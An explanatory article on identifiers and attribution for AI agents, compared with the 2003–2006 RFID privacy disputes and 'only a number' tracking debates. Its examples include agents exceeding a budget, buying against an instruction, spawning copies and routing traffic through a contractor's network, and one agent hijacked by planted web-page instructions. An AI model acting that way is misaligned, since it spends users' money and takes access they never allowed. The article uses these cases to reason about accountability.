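# AI agent identity and attribution: lessons from RFID and other identifier tracking debates

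## What is an agent identifier, and how did RFID tags work?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, with limited human direction. An agent identifier is a value that lets a website, a bank or an investigator tell one agent from another. Governments, standards bodies and researchers are proposing such identifiers, mainly so that someone is accountable for what agents do.

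In the late 1990s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed giving every manufactured item its own number, which a small radio chip would send to any nearby reader. The chips use radio-frequency identification, or RFID. People soon protested because they feared that shops and governments would use the chips to track shoppers. Agent identifiers raise much the same worry, but agents also create a need for accountability that tagged goods did not.

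### One booking, three questions

Suppose a woman asks her agent to book three nights in Chicago for no more than $600, and the agent books a room for $900. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) uses a similar over-budget trip to ask who is responsible. This kind of set-up is now ordinary. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) describes agents that navigate booking sites, compare prices against a user's learned preferences and pay with stored card details, with minimal human intervention.

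The hotel wants to know that a real customer is behind the request and that the booking will hold. It has little interest in which copy of which program sent the request. The woman knows who the customer is, but she needs to find out whose software ignored her limit, and whether the fault lay in the agent or in another program it called.

A court would need to connect the two accounts. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets software agents form contracts for their users, as Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains. Agency law adds the idea of apparent authority. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, which discusses customer-service chatbots, distinguishes what a business allowed its bot to do from what it led customers to believe the bot could do. That reasoning probably favours the hotel in the Chicago booking, because the woman gave her agent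 a working card and the hotel never saw the $600 limit. She would then seek the other $300 from the company that runs the agent. But according to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and the European Union's AI Act does not assign responsibility when a delegated agent acts outside its mandate.

### Agent, instance, principal, operator

The woman is the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The company that runs the agent is the *operator*. Someone who runs an agent on her own computer is both.

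An *agent instance* is one running copy of an agent, as distinct from the product or the model underneath. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance as roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction, so even regenerating a reply creates a new instance. Two instances of the same product can behave differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them. If every instance ignores budgets, the product is at fault, but if only one did so after reading a web page with malicious instructions planted in it, an investigator has to find that instance.

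Counting instances quickly becomes difficult. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household agent that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up the home internet connection, calls in agents from other companies, and ends up routing traffic through a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist. The story could contain one AI actor, or eighteen, or more. The paper therefore distinguishes two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal. "Thick" identity sorts the agents themselves into persistent units with coherent goals, so that the law could reward or penalise them directly. Thin identity is enough for the Chicago dispute and for most disputes that courts are likely to see soon. The case for thick identity depends on the more speculative premise that holding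 humans liable will not be enough once agents run for long periods with little supervision.

Even thin identity has to keep track of software that changes. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), reporting on a workshop about agent infrastructure, want a scheme that can follow agents as they fork, clone and merge, and that works whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

Chan and colleagues define an identifier as a unique string, which may be random, that refers to an instance of an AI system. It is useful because people can link it to information about the instance, which Chan and colleagues call attributes, such as who runs it, what tests the system has passed, and what incidents it has been involved in. Similarly, a regulator uses an aircraft's tail number to find its maintenance history. Existing online labels don't reliably identify instances. A user account distinguishes one customer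 from another, but not two agents working for the same customer. An API token, the string a program presents to get access to a service, usually identifies a user or a device, and other services can't interpret it. A request can include the name of the AI system, but any attacker can copy that name.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

*Identification* singles out a thing, *authentication* checks that it is what it claims to be, *authorization* decides what it may do, and *attribution* links an action to the agent that took it and then to a responsible person or organisation. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks industry separate questions about identifying agents, authenticating them, authorizing them and auditing their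 actions. The Chicago booking shows why these questions need separate answers.

If the agent's request arrives with the label "TravelBot, instance 4471", the hotel can tell it from the others in its queue. The label identifies the request but doesn't authenticate it, because any program could send the same words.

If the operator signs the request with a cryptographic key and the hotel checks the signature, the hotel knows whose software it is dealing with, but it still knows nothing about the $600. Flanagan writes that knowing which software is making a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it.

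An agent can also show authorization without proving identity. It might present an access token that the woman approved weeks ago to allow purchases from her account. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent security, warns that tokens of this common type don't prove identity, so anyone who holds one can use it, including a thief. The separation is also useful because, as Flanagan points out, an agent can show it has the authority to do something without showing who gave it that authority, much as someone can use a gift voucher for dinner without naming the giver.

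Attribution usually comes afterwards, and it can succeed even when the rest is missing. If the hotel received no label, checked no signature and took a booking that the woman had forbidden, the operator's logs, matched against the hotel's confirmation number, might still show which instance made the booking and for whom. Attribution can also fail when everything else seems to be in order. Many people give an agent their own password, so the hotel sees a known account, a correct login and a customer entitled to book, and cannot tell whether the woman or her software made the booking. NIST describes this as a common accountability gap.

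Knowing all the parties does not settle a dispute either. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes an agent that is asked to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and buys it anyway. The retailer can show an order through the user's account, the agent provider the instruction not to buy, and the payment service the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The retailer saw a valid token, and the instruction not to buy never left the provider's systems. Luitel proposes a signed record that links the account, the agent and the particular task, and that both the retailer and the payment service can check. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting with a user's delegated authority to keep real-time records of what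 they do, but it would not expressly require evidence that covers all the companies involved.

### Why identify agents at all?

Flanagan gives four reasons: liability, security, better service and commercial interest. These require quite different information, and some require very little.

Assigning liability requires the most detail about people, but rarely right away. Someone must be able to find the principal, the operator and the limits of the task after something goes wrong. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes unique identifiers for this purpose, which would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. The hotel does not need to hold any of those names at the time of booking, as long as somebody does.

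Security problems need a faster response. The operator of a website flooded with requests wants to slow or block the source within seconds, and a stable label is enough for that. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to the process numbers in an operating system, which let a computer restrict one misbehaving program and leave the others running. It also acknowledges that attackers could steal the IDs or use them to target particular agents and their users.

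Providing better service requires even less information. A hotel only needs to know that its visitor is an agent, not which agent, to send prices and conditions in a form that software handles easily.

Commercial interest has no such natural limit. An agent that compares every hotel and pays without seeing an advertisement or an upgrade offer is bad for some sellers. Those sellers would like to know whose agent it is, what the person bought last time and how much she is prepared to pay. Because one identifier can serve all four purposes, a label that a website demands for liability works just as well for setting prices, unless its design or a rule prevents that.

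### How a passive RFID tag works

Most tags on retail goods are passive, meaning that they have no battery. Each is a chip bonded to an antenna. Drawing on NIST's *Guidelines for Securing RFID Systems*, a reading goes like this:

1. A reader broadcasts a radio signal.
2. The signal induces a small electric current in any tag within range, enough to run the chip.
3. The chip replies with its stored number. The reply has only a fraction of the power of the reader's signal, which is why passive tags work only at short distances.
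4. The reader passes the number to a computer, which may query a database elsewhere to find out what the item is and where it has been.

Radio waves pass through many materials, so the reader does not need a line of sight to the tag. A fast system can read several hundred tags a second. The tag does not verify the reader's identity. PolyGAIT's *The Internet of Things* notes that, under the main standard for retail tags, any reader that issues the right commands can read the number.

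That number is normally an Electronic Product Code, or EPC. NIST lists four fields: a header that gives the type of code, a manager number for the organisation that assigned the code (often the manufacturer), an object class for the kind of product, and a serial number for the individual item. The version most common in retail stores these fields in 96 bits. Nextwaves' *EPC encoding*, a vendor's guide, gives the example 3034257BF7194E4000001A85. This decodes to the product number 80614141123458, which is shared by every item of that product, and the serial number 6789, which identifies the individual item.

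An ordinary barcode identifies a product but not the individual item. *RFID is X-ray vision* (Stajano, 2005) calculates that the 13-digit European barcode has room for a million manufacturers with 100,000 products each. The 96-bit code, in the layout the paper describes, has room for 256 million manufacturers, 16 million products per manufacturer, and 64 billion serial numbers per product. A barcode scanner reads the same number from every can in a 24-pack of beer, while an RFID reader gets a different number from every tagged razor cartridge in a warehouse. Serial numbers do not require radio, however. GS1, the body that maintains both systems, has extended its tag standard so that barcodes and tags can carry the same data. RFID was new for privacy because it combined a unique number for each item with a way to read that number without the owner noticing.

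A stranger needs the database to learn an item's history from its EPC, and PolyGAIT calls a bare EPC not terribly useful without one. But the format is public, and NIST warns that anyone can decode the manager and object class fields to learn about a business's activity. An organisation can avoid this by loading its tags with random or plain serial numbers instead.

Distance limits all of this, and it varies with the type of tag:

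- **Low and high frequency, passive.** These sit in animal implants and contactless cards. NIST gives 7 to 15 centimetres for one widely used card standard. Scientific American's *RFID--A Key to Automating Everything* (2004) puts the older tags in this group at under a metre.
- **Ultra-high frequency, passive.** These are the tags for cartons and retail goods. NIST gives up to 3 metres, while PolyGAIT says that someone might read one from 10 to 20 metres away.
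- **Active.** A battery gives these tags a longer range, at the price of a bigger, dearer tag with a limited life.

The two figures for ultra-high frequency conflict less than they appear to, because NIST gives the range of a typical system, while PolyGAIT warns about the range an unauthorised reader might achieve.

### From tags to agents

| RFID in a shop | AI agent online | Where the match is loose |
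|---|---|---|
| Tag | Agent instance | A tag stays on one object; software can copy itself |
| Electronic Product Code | Agent identifier | An EPC usually reveals the maker and product type; an agent identifier may be random |
| Shopper | Principal | A shopper may not know about the tag; a principal chose to use the agent |
| Reader | Website or other service | A reader works within metres; a website takes requests from anywhere |
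| Product database | Registry | A product database describes goods; a registry can lead to a person |

The main difference is that an RFID tag only responds to a reader, while an AI agent can take actions that affect other people. The number on a razor cartridge's tag was used for stock control, and strangers had no good claim to know who was carrying the razor. But an agent can run up a $900 hotel bill or break into a network, and the people affected do have a claim to find someone responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives this as the reason IDs could be much more useful for agents than for other AI systems.

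An agent's request can also reveal more than an RFID tag, which sends a number. The request may include a trip's destination, dates and price limit along with any identifier. Flanagan compares knowing that someone looked at several airline websites with knowing that they asked for a cheap flight that would accommodate a medical condition and get them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

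## Why did shoppers and privacy groups oppose RFID tags, and what did they win?

Shoppers and privacy groups opposed RFID tags because a hidden chip with its own serial number could still be scanned after the sale, and a shop could link that number to whoever bought the item. Their campaign peaked from 2003 to 2006. It embarrassed several large companies, helped to end or change a few trials, and prompted the industry to write voluntary rules. It led to no US law on tags in shop goods, and retailers later tagged individual items anyway.

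### How the campaign began

The Auto-ID Center, an industry-funded research programme at MIT, started work on the Electronic Product Code in 1999. Public opposition came more than three years later, after Gillette agreed to buy 500 million tags. The trade publication RFID Journal broke the news of the order, and its article *Opposition to RFID Tracking Grows* (2003) quotes a reader who promised to move every Gillette product to the wrong shelf and grow a beard.

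The order also caught the attention of Katherine Albrecht, the founder of Consumers Against Supermarket Privacy Invasion and Numbering (CASPIAN). In *Radio-Frequency Identification*, a look back at the controversy, the communication scholar Frith writes that CASPIAN began by protesting against supermarket loyalty cards, but that this campaign never gained much support. RFID proved a much better target for the group's protests than loyalty cards had been.

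*Radio Frequency IDentification* (2005), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report on a June 2004 workshop, describes an October 2003 survey of more than 1,000 consumers in which 77% did not know of RFID. Privacy was the leading worry among those who did. In a later survey of more than 8,000 people, those who first learned about RFID from the interviewer were more worried than those who already knew of it. One of the firms behind that survey concluded that companies should tell people about the benefits before they found out about RFID for themselves. But in Procter & Gamble's own research, 78% of consumers reacted negatively on privacy grounds and did not find the industry's reassurances compelling, according to Pinsent Masons' *Wal-Mart accused of unethical RFID trial*.

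### Benetton's tags

The first big dispute began on 11 March 2003, when the chip maker Philips said in a press release that clothes in Benetton's Sisley line "have been fitted" with RFID labels (carried by SecureIDNews, 2003). According to press reports, the plan covered 15 million tags and 5,000 shops. The privacy group CASPIAN called for a boycott.

On 4 April, Benetton (2003) said that none of the more than 100 million garments it sold contained a microchip, that it had not yet done any feasibility study for industrial use, and that it reserved the right to decide later. But its other statements differed. In an Italian version dated a day earlier, Benetton said that it had finished its internal tests and that RFID was not economically justified for the time being. In another statement dated 4 April, it said it had dropped RFID because the technology offered no significant benefits. That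 statement gives the number of garments as 140 million, so it may be a later revision.

In June the marketing director, Mauro Benetton, gave yet another version, saying "We never stopped the test" in RFID Journal's *Benetton Explains RFID Privacy Flap* (2003). He blamed Philips for much of the confusion, saying that Benetton had no plan to tag 15 million garments that year and had about 1,800 shops, not 5,000. He was also president of Lab ID, the company that was to install the system, although Benetton's April statement had denied that any supplier had company or financial links with the group.

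The Philips claim that the clothes already carried chips was therefore probably wrong, but Benetton did plan to track individual garments. Information Age's *Benetton feels privacy heat* reports that the company's consulting chief information officer had confirmed to journalists that it would track cartons first and garments later. Frith credits the protests with ending the trial. The company's own statements support the weaker claim that the boycott made Benetton publicly distance itself from the project, though cost may have been reason enough to drop it.

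### The shelf that photographed shoppers

Gillette wanted its tags for a "smart shelf". A reader in the shelf would detect when packets of razors were removed, so that staff could restock or respond when somebody took ten at once. In August 2003 CASPIAN called for a worldwide boycott of Gillette. Pinsent Masons reported at the time that Albrecht alleged the shelf also took pictures of customers who handled the packets.

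Taipei Times (2003), reprinting a Guardian report that began with a tip from Albrecht, describes an RFID trial at a Tesco supermarket in Cambridge, England. Lifting a packet of Mach3 blades triggered a camera at the shelf, a second camera took a picture at the checkout, and security staff compared the two. Tesco admitted the trial but insisted that it was about stock, not security. The store's manager, however, had already described showing police photographs of a thief. The Guardian reported no attempt to identify the other shoppers or to follow anyone out of the shop. Identifying a person depended on the photograph, since the tag only triggered a camera.

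Wal-Mart cancelled its trial of the shelf at a store in Brockton, Massachusetts, in July 2003, before it began, so the shelf there photographed nobody. Anderson's *Wal-Mart Pulls Tags Off RFID Test* quotes a Wal-Mart spokesman, who said that workers never completely installed the shelf and that the store never had products with chips in them. The fact-checking site Snopes also concluded that the trial did not take place. Later accounts tend to conflate the two shops, and Frith's describes the Brockton shelf as a pilot that Wal-Mart rolled out with a camera.

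Campaigners claimed victory over both companies, and both companies disagreed. Wal-Mart said it wanted to concentrate on warehouses and pallets. The timing made people suspicious, because Wal-Mart cancelled its test days after dozens of documents labelled "confidential", about how to ease consumers' privacy worries, were found on the Auto-ID Center's website (Kelly, 2003). The Center said the label was a mistake. In *The Shelved Shelf*, Roberti (2003), who edited RFID Journal and was obviously sympathetic to the technology, makes the case for believing Wal-Mart. The company had been postponing the test since January, and its chief information officer had shown an audience the box of tangled wires that each four-foot section of shelf required. Roberti seems about right in thinking that privacy might have played a small part, since a company has little reason to risk bad press over something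 it doesn't much need.

Tesco said its razor trial had come to a natural end. It continued a second trial, on DVDs, at a shop in Sandhurst. SecureIDNews' *Tesco Continues Item Level Trials* (2003) notes that the DVD trial did not involve cameras.

A third case became public in November 2003. For four months earlier that year, Procter & Gamble researchers in Cincinnati had used webcams to watch shoppers at a lipstick display in a Wal-Mart in Broken Arrow, Oklahoma, while RFID readers under the shelf tracked the lipstick packets. CASPIAN called the test secret spying. The Register's *Wal-Mart turns customers into RFID lab rats* reports that Wal-Mart first denied the test, then confirmed it.

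RFID Journal's *The Real Scandal* (2003) replies that the cameras were there to check the stock, that Procter & Gamble saved no images, that the tags had a range of under an inch, and that no database connected their numbers to anyone. If so, the companies identified nobody. But the "secret" part of the allegation is better supported than RFID Journal allowed. According to a Procter & Gamble spokeswoman, the sign at the display told customers about closed-circuit television and "electronic merchandise security systems". Few people would have understood from this that the packet contained a radio chip, or that somebody in Ohio was watching by camera.

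### Metro's loyalty cards

The German retailer Metro came closest to what campaigners feared, because it put RFID chips in loyalty cards, which were tied to individual customers. It did this at its Future Store in Rheinberg, a supermarket where it tested new technology. A Metro spokesman said that each chip held only a customer number and that the sole purpose was to check ages (Blau, 2004, *Metro Store bows to pressure from anti-RFID activists*). When a shopper held the card to a reader to watch a film trailer, the system looked up the shopper's age in a database.

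A participant at the FTC workshop pointed out that a shop with tagged loyalty cards could also recognise customers as they came in and adjust its marketing or service to their purchase history. Nobody showed that Metro did this. Just before a demonstration at the end of February 2004, Metro decided to go back to barcodes, and it was to replace 10,000 cards. Only about 40 protesters turned up, according to *German revolt against RFID*, an article in the archive of FoeBuD, the digital rights group that organised the demonstration.

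This was the campaign's clearest win over a retailer, since Metro cited the protests as its reason. But Metro gave up little, because it kept testing tags on razor blades, cream cheese and shampoo, and that November it began a commercial rollout in its supply chain. Customers could use a deactivator at the exit, but at the time of the protest it erased only the product code, not the chip's serial number. Metro promised that by the middle of the year it would have a machine that erased both.

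### What the groups asked for

On 14 November 2003 CASPIAN published its *Position Statement on the Use of RFID on Consumer Products* jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other organisations. By the FTC's count, 45 organisations eventually supported it. Its demands were much more moderate than the boycotts.

The groups wanted a flat ban on three practices:

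- forcing or pressuring customers to accept a tag in what they buy, whether live or dormant
- tracking people through tagged goods without their informed, written consent
- using RFID to reduce anonymity, for example by putting chips in banknotes

They also wanted people to remain free to find and disable tags in their own belongings.

The opponents accepted RFID where it would not expose consumers to an active tag with a unique number. Drug companies could track medicines as far as the pharmacy, and manufacturers could track goods as far as the shop, as long as someone removed or destroyed the tags before customers came into contact with them. A tag could stay in a computer for its whole life to warn of toxic parts at the landfill, if it sent a generic message instead of a serial number.

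Privacy groups asked manufacturers and retailers for a voluntary moratorium on tagging individual consumer goods until a neutral body had assessed the technology, perhaps one modeled on the US Congress's defunct Office of Technology Assessment. In the meantime, they wanted companies that used RFID to disclose their tags, readers and purposes, collect no more than they needed, submit to outside security checks, and be legally responsible for following these principles. The groups did not think that disabling tags at the checkout would be enough on its own, partly because nearly all the intrusions they knew of had happened in the shop before customers reached the checkout.

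### The industry's replies

Companies first answered that the campaign was attacking a practice that hardly existed, the tagging of individual items. Wal-Mart and Metro wanted tags on pallets and cases, which shoppers would rarely see. At the FTC workshop, speakers put the price of a tag at 20 to 40 cents and did not expect it to fall to five cents before 2008. A representative of a retail trade association expected no widespread tagging of individual items for at least ten years. The campaigners did not really dispute this. They had accepted tags on pallets, and they expected tag prices to fall, as computer and calculator prices had.

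One speaker at the workshop said the tags had a short range, because reading one from a distance took an antenna the size of a plate and a great deal of power. CASPIAN answered that a short range can help with tracking people, because a reader in the floor that works at two inches picks up only the tag in the shoe on top of it. Tag readers at the entrances to buildings would also be enough, so nobody would have to cover a whole town with them.

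The industry argued that tracking customers would not be profitable. *RFID Tags and Privacy*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that a five-cent chip would add 10% to the cost of a fifty-cent candy bar. It also predicts that companies would guard their data from competitors, preventing a shared network for tracking shoppers. The cost argument works for cheap items like candy bars, but the same chip would add only 0.1% to the cost of a $50 pair of jeans.

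RFID Journal's *A Setback for RFID?* (2003) estimates that identifying customers at the doors of Benetton's supposed 5,000 shops would cost $5 million for readers and at least another $5 million for computers, and doubts that the investment would ever pay for itself. The article calls these figures extremely conservative, but $10 million is $2,000 a shop, which a clothing chain could afford if it had a use for the information. The argument that tracking would not pay therefore depended mostly on the claim that retailers had no such use. Some people in the industry thought otherwise. Information Age mentions proposals for screens that would greet returning customers by name when they walked in wearing their purchases.

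The British retailer Marks & Spencer responded better, by designing its trial to make tracking difficult. The company consulted privacy organisations before tagging menswear in a few shops. It put the chips in large, visible paper labels that customers could tear off and did not need for a return. Staff read the labels only when the shop was closed and never at the till, so the system created no record linking a tag's number to a buyer. The company still got the accurate stock count it wanted.

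### The rules that followed

*Benetton on RFID and Privacy Worries* (Roberti, 2003) describes three consumer rights that the Auto-ID Center proposed in September 2003. People would have the right to know about tags and readers, to have the tags in their purchases permanently deactivated at no cost, and to buy tagged goods without anyone linking their personal information to the tag's number.

The industry finally adopted weaker rules. The guidelines that GS1 administers, which date from January 2005, require companies to mark tagged products with a symbol, provide information about the technology, and tell customers what choices they have to discard, remove "or in the future disable" the tags. They replace the right to free deactivation with a right to be told about these options. They also drop the third right, and companies instead promise to obey applicable laws and publish their policies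 on personal data. If a tag is inside the product and can't be removed, the company should make sure customers know about it before they buy.

The guidelines are voluntary. GS1 promised to monitor their use and act as a forum for complaints, but the guidelines set no penalties. The FTC staff noted in 2005 that nobody had yet announced how enforcement would work, and recommended that any such programme include "meaningful accountability provisions". Evidence of compliance is thin. In RFID Journal's *GS1 Updates Privacy Guidelines for EPC Technology* (2013), Roberti, who had followed the subject closely, wrote only that he hoped retailers had read the guidelines and were following them.

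Proposals for binding rules in the United States mostly failed. Legislators in California, Maryland, Massachusetts and Utah, among other states, introduced bills requiring retailers to disclose tags on consumer goods, but none had become law by the time of the FTC's report. The FTC staff preferred self-regulation. One workshop participant argued that the agency could already act against companies that misrepresented their privacy practices, which would give published voluntary promises some legal weight. The day after the report came out, a task force of Republican senators pledged to protect RFID from "premature regulation" (Quirk, 2005, *FTC doesn't want to get involved in rulemaking for now*). Some states did ban the compulsory implantation of chips in people, which no retailer had proposed. Frith lists California, North Dakota, Oklahoma and Wisconsin.

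Europe went further, at least in its official guidance. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the implementation of privacy and data protection principles* (2009) called on shops to use a common European sign to tell customers about tags and readers. It also reversed the default by asking shops to remove or deactivate tags at the point of sale, free of charge, unless the customer expressly agreed to keep them working.

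Deactivation by default had a large exception. Any organisation that used RFID was to assess its effects on privacy and data protection, under a common framework that followed in 2011. McGuireWoods' *Radio Frequency Identification* explains that the default applied only where this assessment found that live tags were a likely threat to privacy or personal data. RFID Journal's *European Commission Issues RFID Privacy Recommendations* (2009) reports that the retailer would do the assessing, so a company that wanted to keep its tags live would also be the first to judge whether they were a threat.

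*EU supports RFID with proper protection of consumers' privacy*, from the digital rights network EDRi, states that the Recommendation was not binding. Member states had to tell the Commission how they would ensure it was met, according to Out-Law, but those plans don't show what shops did. Europe's binding protection came from its general data protection law, which already covered personal data that companies collected through RFID.

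### Tags on individual items

Item tagging began in clothing, where the economics had always looked best. In July 2010 news reports described Wal-Mart's plan to put removable tags on jeans and underwear. By 2013 clothing companies were asking GS1 whether they could sew tags into fabric labels. GS1 agreed, provided that customers were notified and could easily cut out the tag or the whole label, though it warned that customers might lose the washing instructions. Data Collection Online (2009) reported sales of 2.2 billion RFID tags worldwide in 2008, a third of them in Europe, but that figure includes toll tags and labels for shipping containers. Frith writes that the kind of tagging that set off boycotts in the early 2000s is finally becoming widespread, with a small fraction of the attention. Web searches for RFID peaked around 2007.

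Frith thinks the protests possibly delayed this, but cost and technical trouble seem to have mattered more, judging by Wal-Mart's warehouses. In July 2003 the company planned to have readers in all 103 of its distribution centres by 2005. By January 2006, according to Baseline's *Wal-Mart's Faltering RFID Initiative*, it was hoping to have them in at most 12 out of roughly 130, and it later reshaped the whole programme amid doubts about the gains. Privacy groups had never objected to tags in warehouses, and if RFID struggled there, it would have struggled on shop shelves even without CASPIAN's opposition.

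The feared uses of RFID were practical inside shops, contrary to the claim that they never were. Tesco photographed people who picked up razors, and Metro gave 10,000 customers a card that a radio reader could recognise. But no one showed in any of the disputed trials that a company had followed a shopper outside its own shops, and the industry was right that a citywide network of readers had no obvious buyer.

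It is harder to judge whether the protests prevented harm. They probably affected how companies used the tags. Metro withdrew its cards, Marks & Spencer consulted privacy groups before its trial, and the industry created the symbol on tagged products to avoid another controversy like Benetton's. Frith suggests that the protests may have scared companies into better privacy practices, which might explain why retail RFID had produced no major scandal in the previous ten years, but adds that nobody can know for sure. Frith's other explanation is that companies can now draw on people's phone data, browsing history and card purchases, which may make the information from a tag in a sweater seem quaint.

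## How can a number without a name be used to follow a person?

Anyone who records the same number in several places can link the sightings into a trail. Identifying the person once, such as through a card payment, attaches a name to the whole trail, including earlier sightings. Companies and governments have often defended an identifier as "only a number", which was usually true of what the chip or card contained but does not address the worry about tracking.

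Suppose a reader at a railway station picks up tag 6789 at 8:10 every weekday, and a reader at a clinic picks it up on three Thursdays. A shop's reader then picks up the same tag, along with two other people's tags, while a customer pays by card. The shop can't yet tell which tag is hers, but probably only one of the three will be there the next time she pays. Anyone who holds all the records can then link the name on her card to the clinic visits.

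Alton Towers, an English amusement park, used numbers to track visitors for a harmless purpose. *How RFID Tags Could Be Used to Track Unsuspecting People*, a Scientific American article by CASPIAN's founder, Katherine Albrecht, describes wristbands with numbered tags that the park offered to visitors. Readers around the park detected the wristbands and triggered video cameras, and the system filed each person's footage under the wristband's number, without needing a name. At the end of the day, the visitor could get a DVD of that footage.

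### The tag in a visitor's form

In 2005 the US Department of Homeland Security began putting RFID tags in Form I-94, the arrival and departure record it gives to foreign visitors. The tags were part of a border programme called US-VISIT, and each held a number that pointed to the visitor's file in a government database. The department's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the US-VISIT Program* (2005) says that the chip contained "only a unique code number" and nothing about the traveller. According to Washington Technology's *Skinner* (2006), the department's inspector general counted this as a privacy protection, and the programme had issued 149,414 tagged forms by the end of 2005. GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, reported the programme's view that the number would mean nothing to outsiders because they could not get into the database.

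That is a good defence against a stranger who wants the visitor's name or passport number, but two readings of the tag are still enough to show a stranger whether the same visitor has come back. Adam Shostack's *The Assignment of a Mandatory Identifier*, a blog post about the inspector general's findings, predicts that all sorts of people would capture the number and use it to link their databases.

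The Department of Homeland Security acknowledged a "low risk" that someone could use the tag to follow a visitor around the country. It had rejected satellite-positioning devices and constantly transmitting tags because they would make such surveillance easier. To limit the risk, it relied on the tag's short range and on a number format that would not mark the holder as a foreign visitor. One database in the department's own system logged border crossings by tag number, without a name, and a second combined this log with biographic records to produce the person's complete travel history.

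In practice the tags were hard to read. GAO reported that at one crossing in Blaine, Washington, readers correctly identified 14% of 166 test vehicles, against a target of 70%. This is evidence against following someone from a single drive past a reader, but it is weaker evidence about repeated trips. At 14% a time, a driver who passed ten times would have a 78% chance of being read at least once if the attempts were independent. They would not be entirely independent, because an earlier trial found that metallic tinted windows interfered with reading, so the system would miss some cars nearly every time. Commenters on Shostack's post pointed out that visitors kept the I-94 form in their passports and did not carry it all day. A trail of I-94 readings would therefore have had many gaps.

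### A driving licence with a radio tag

People carry their driving licences all day. In early 2008 Washington State began issuing "enhanced" licences, which residents could use instead of a passport at land and sea borders. Each contained an Electronic Product Code tag, which industry had designed for tracking goods. The Washington State Department of Licensing still reassures drivers that the tag holds no personal information, only a unique reference number.

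ACLU of Washington's *Washington State Enhanced Driver's Licenses vs. U.S. Passports* (2007) compares the number in the state's enhanced driver's licence to Social Security numbers, which also began as plain numbers for a single purpose. The licence sent the same number at every reading, while new US passports generated a random one each time. Encrypting the licence's number would not have been enough to prevent tracking. The DHS Data Privacy and Integrity Advisory Committee's *The Use of RFID for Human Identity Verification* (2006) explains that an encrypted value that never changes still identifies its holder, much as a nickname does.

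In *EPC RFID Tag Security Weaknesses and Defenses*, Koscher, Juels and colleagues tested how far away the licence could be read. The range was at least 50 metres down a long hallway, at least two metres when the licence was in a wallet close to the body, and some tens of centimetres even in the protective sleeve that the state supplied. So a reader in a doorway could pick up a licence in somebody's pocket, but one across a crowded street probably could not.

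A shop could learn who the licence holder was without the state's database. Albrecht cites an IBM patent, filed in 2001 and granted in 2006, for tracking people around shops by the tags they carry. The tags hold no personal data, so under IBM's plan the shop would get it when the person used a credit card, bank card or shopper card. Scientific American adds that somebody has to link the tag to the person only once. At the time of the article, IBM's tracking unit was still only a patent.

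The law changed after the licences appeared. In 2007 the ACLU of Washington warned that nothing prohibited unauthorised reading. The state then made it a felony to read a tag for fraud, identity theft or another illegal purpose, but Albrecht objected that marketers were still free to read tags. The Washington State Department of Licensing now describes a wider offence, covering anyone who intentionally reads a licence without the holder's knowledge or consent. That should deter shops, but drivers cannot tell when a hidden reader has scanned their licences.

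*FAQ on Passport Cards* (2009) calls the number a licence plate "of sorts" and describes how police could scan the crowd at a political rally and identify people later. It treats criminals copying the cards as a greater danger than tracking, and notes that mobile phones transmit much further than any of these tags. It still counts privacy as a concern because people sometimes carry a licence and no other device.

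### Singling people out without a serial number

Tags without serial numbers could still single out a person. In *RFID Privacy*, Garfinkel, Juels and Pappu (2005) call the set of tags a person carries a "constellation", which others can use to track that person without knowing who they are. Many people might own the same coat, watch or shoes, but very few would wear all three together.

Suppose there are *N* people, a fraction *p* of them share each of *k* traits, and the traits are independent. The expected number of people who match on every trait is *N* × *p*^*k*. In a city of 1,000,000 where one person in 1,000 has each trait:

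| Traits observed | Expected number of matches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.001 |

The last figure means that if a reader has already recorded someone with all three traits, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that anyone else in the city has them too.

The same calculation works for the fields in an agent's profile, with a different fraction for each field. In an invented example, one agent in 10 is the same product, one in 20 runs the same version, one in 50 has the same language and region settings, and one in 100 has the same set of connected tools. Among a million agents, the expected number of matches is 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 1. If one request in 200 is for a wheelchair-accessible room, adding that detail lowers the expected number to 0.005.

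But these fields are not independent, and treating them as if they were can produce a large error. Most people who use a given product will have its latest version and its default tools. If half the users of this product run the same version, and four-fifths of those have the same tools, the expected number of matches on the four fields is 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/50 × 4/5 = 800. Dependence can also make people easier to find. Many agents may have their language set to Portuguese, and many may have their region set to Japan, but few will have both.

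Real phones show the same clustering. *Can Machine Learning Break Wi-Fi Privacy?* (Puig, Michaelides and colleagues, 2026) lists the 16-bit codes that 22 phones sent out when looking for Wi-Fi networks. Each code describes some of the phone's hardware features. If all 65,536 values were equally likely, the chance that at least two of the phones shared a value would be less than half a per cent. But a OnePlus, a Huawei and a Xiaomi phone all sent the same value, and several other phones shared values too.

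### The Pentium III serial number

There was an "only a number" dispute over computers before there was one over RFID. In January 1999 Intel disclosed that its new Pentium III processor would contain a serial number, which it said would make online commerce more secure. Intel said the number identified the processor "and, by association, its system" (quoted in Shimpi, 1999, *Intel Pentium III*). Software could read the number with a machine instruction built for the purpose (Gladman, 1999, *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*).

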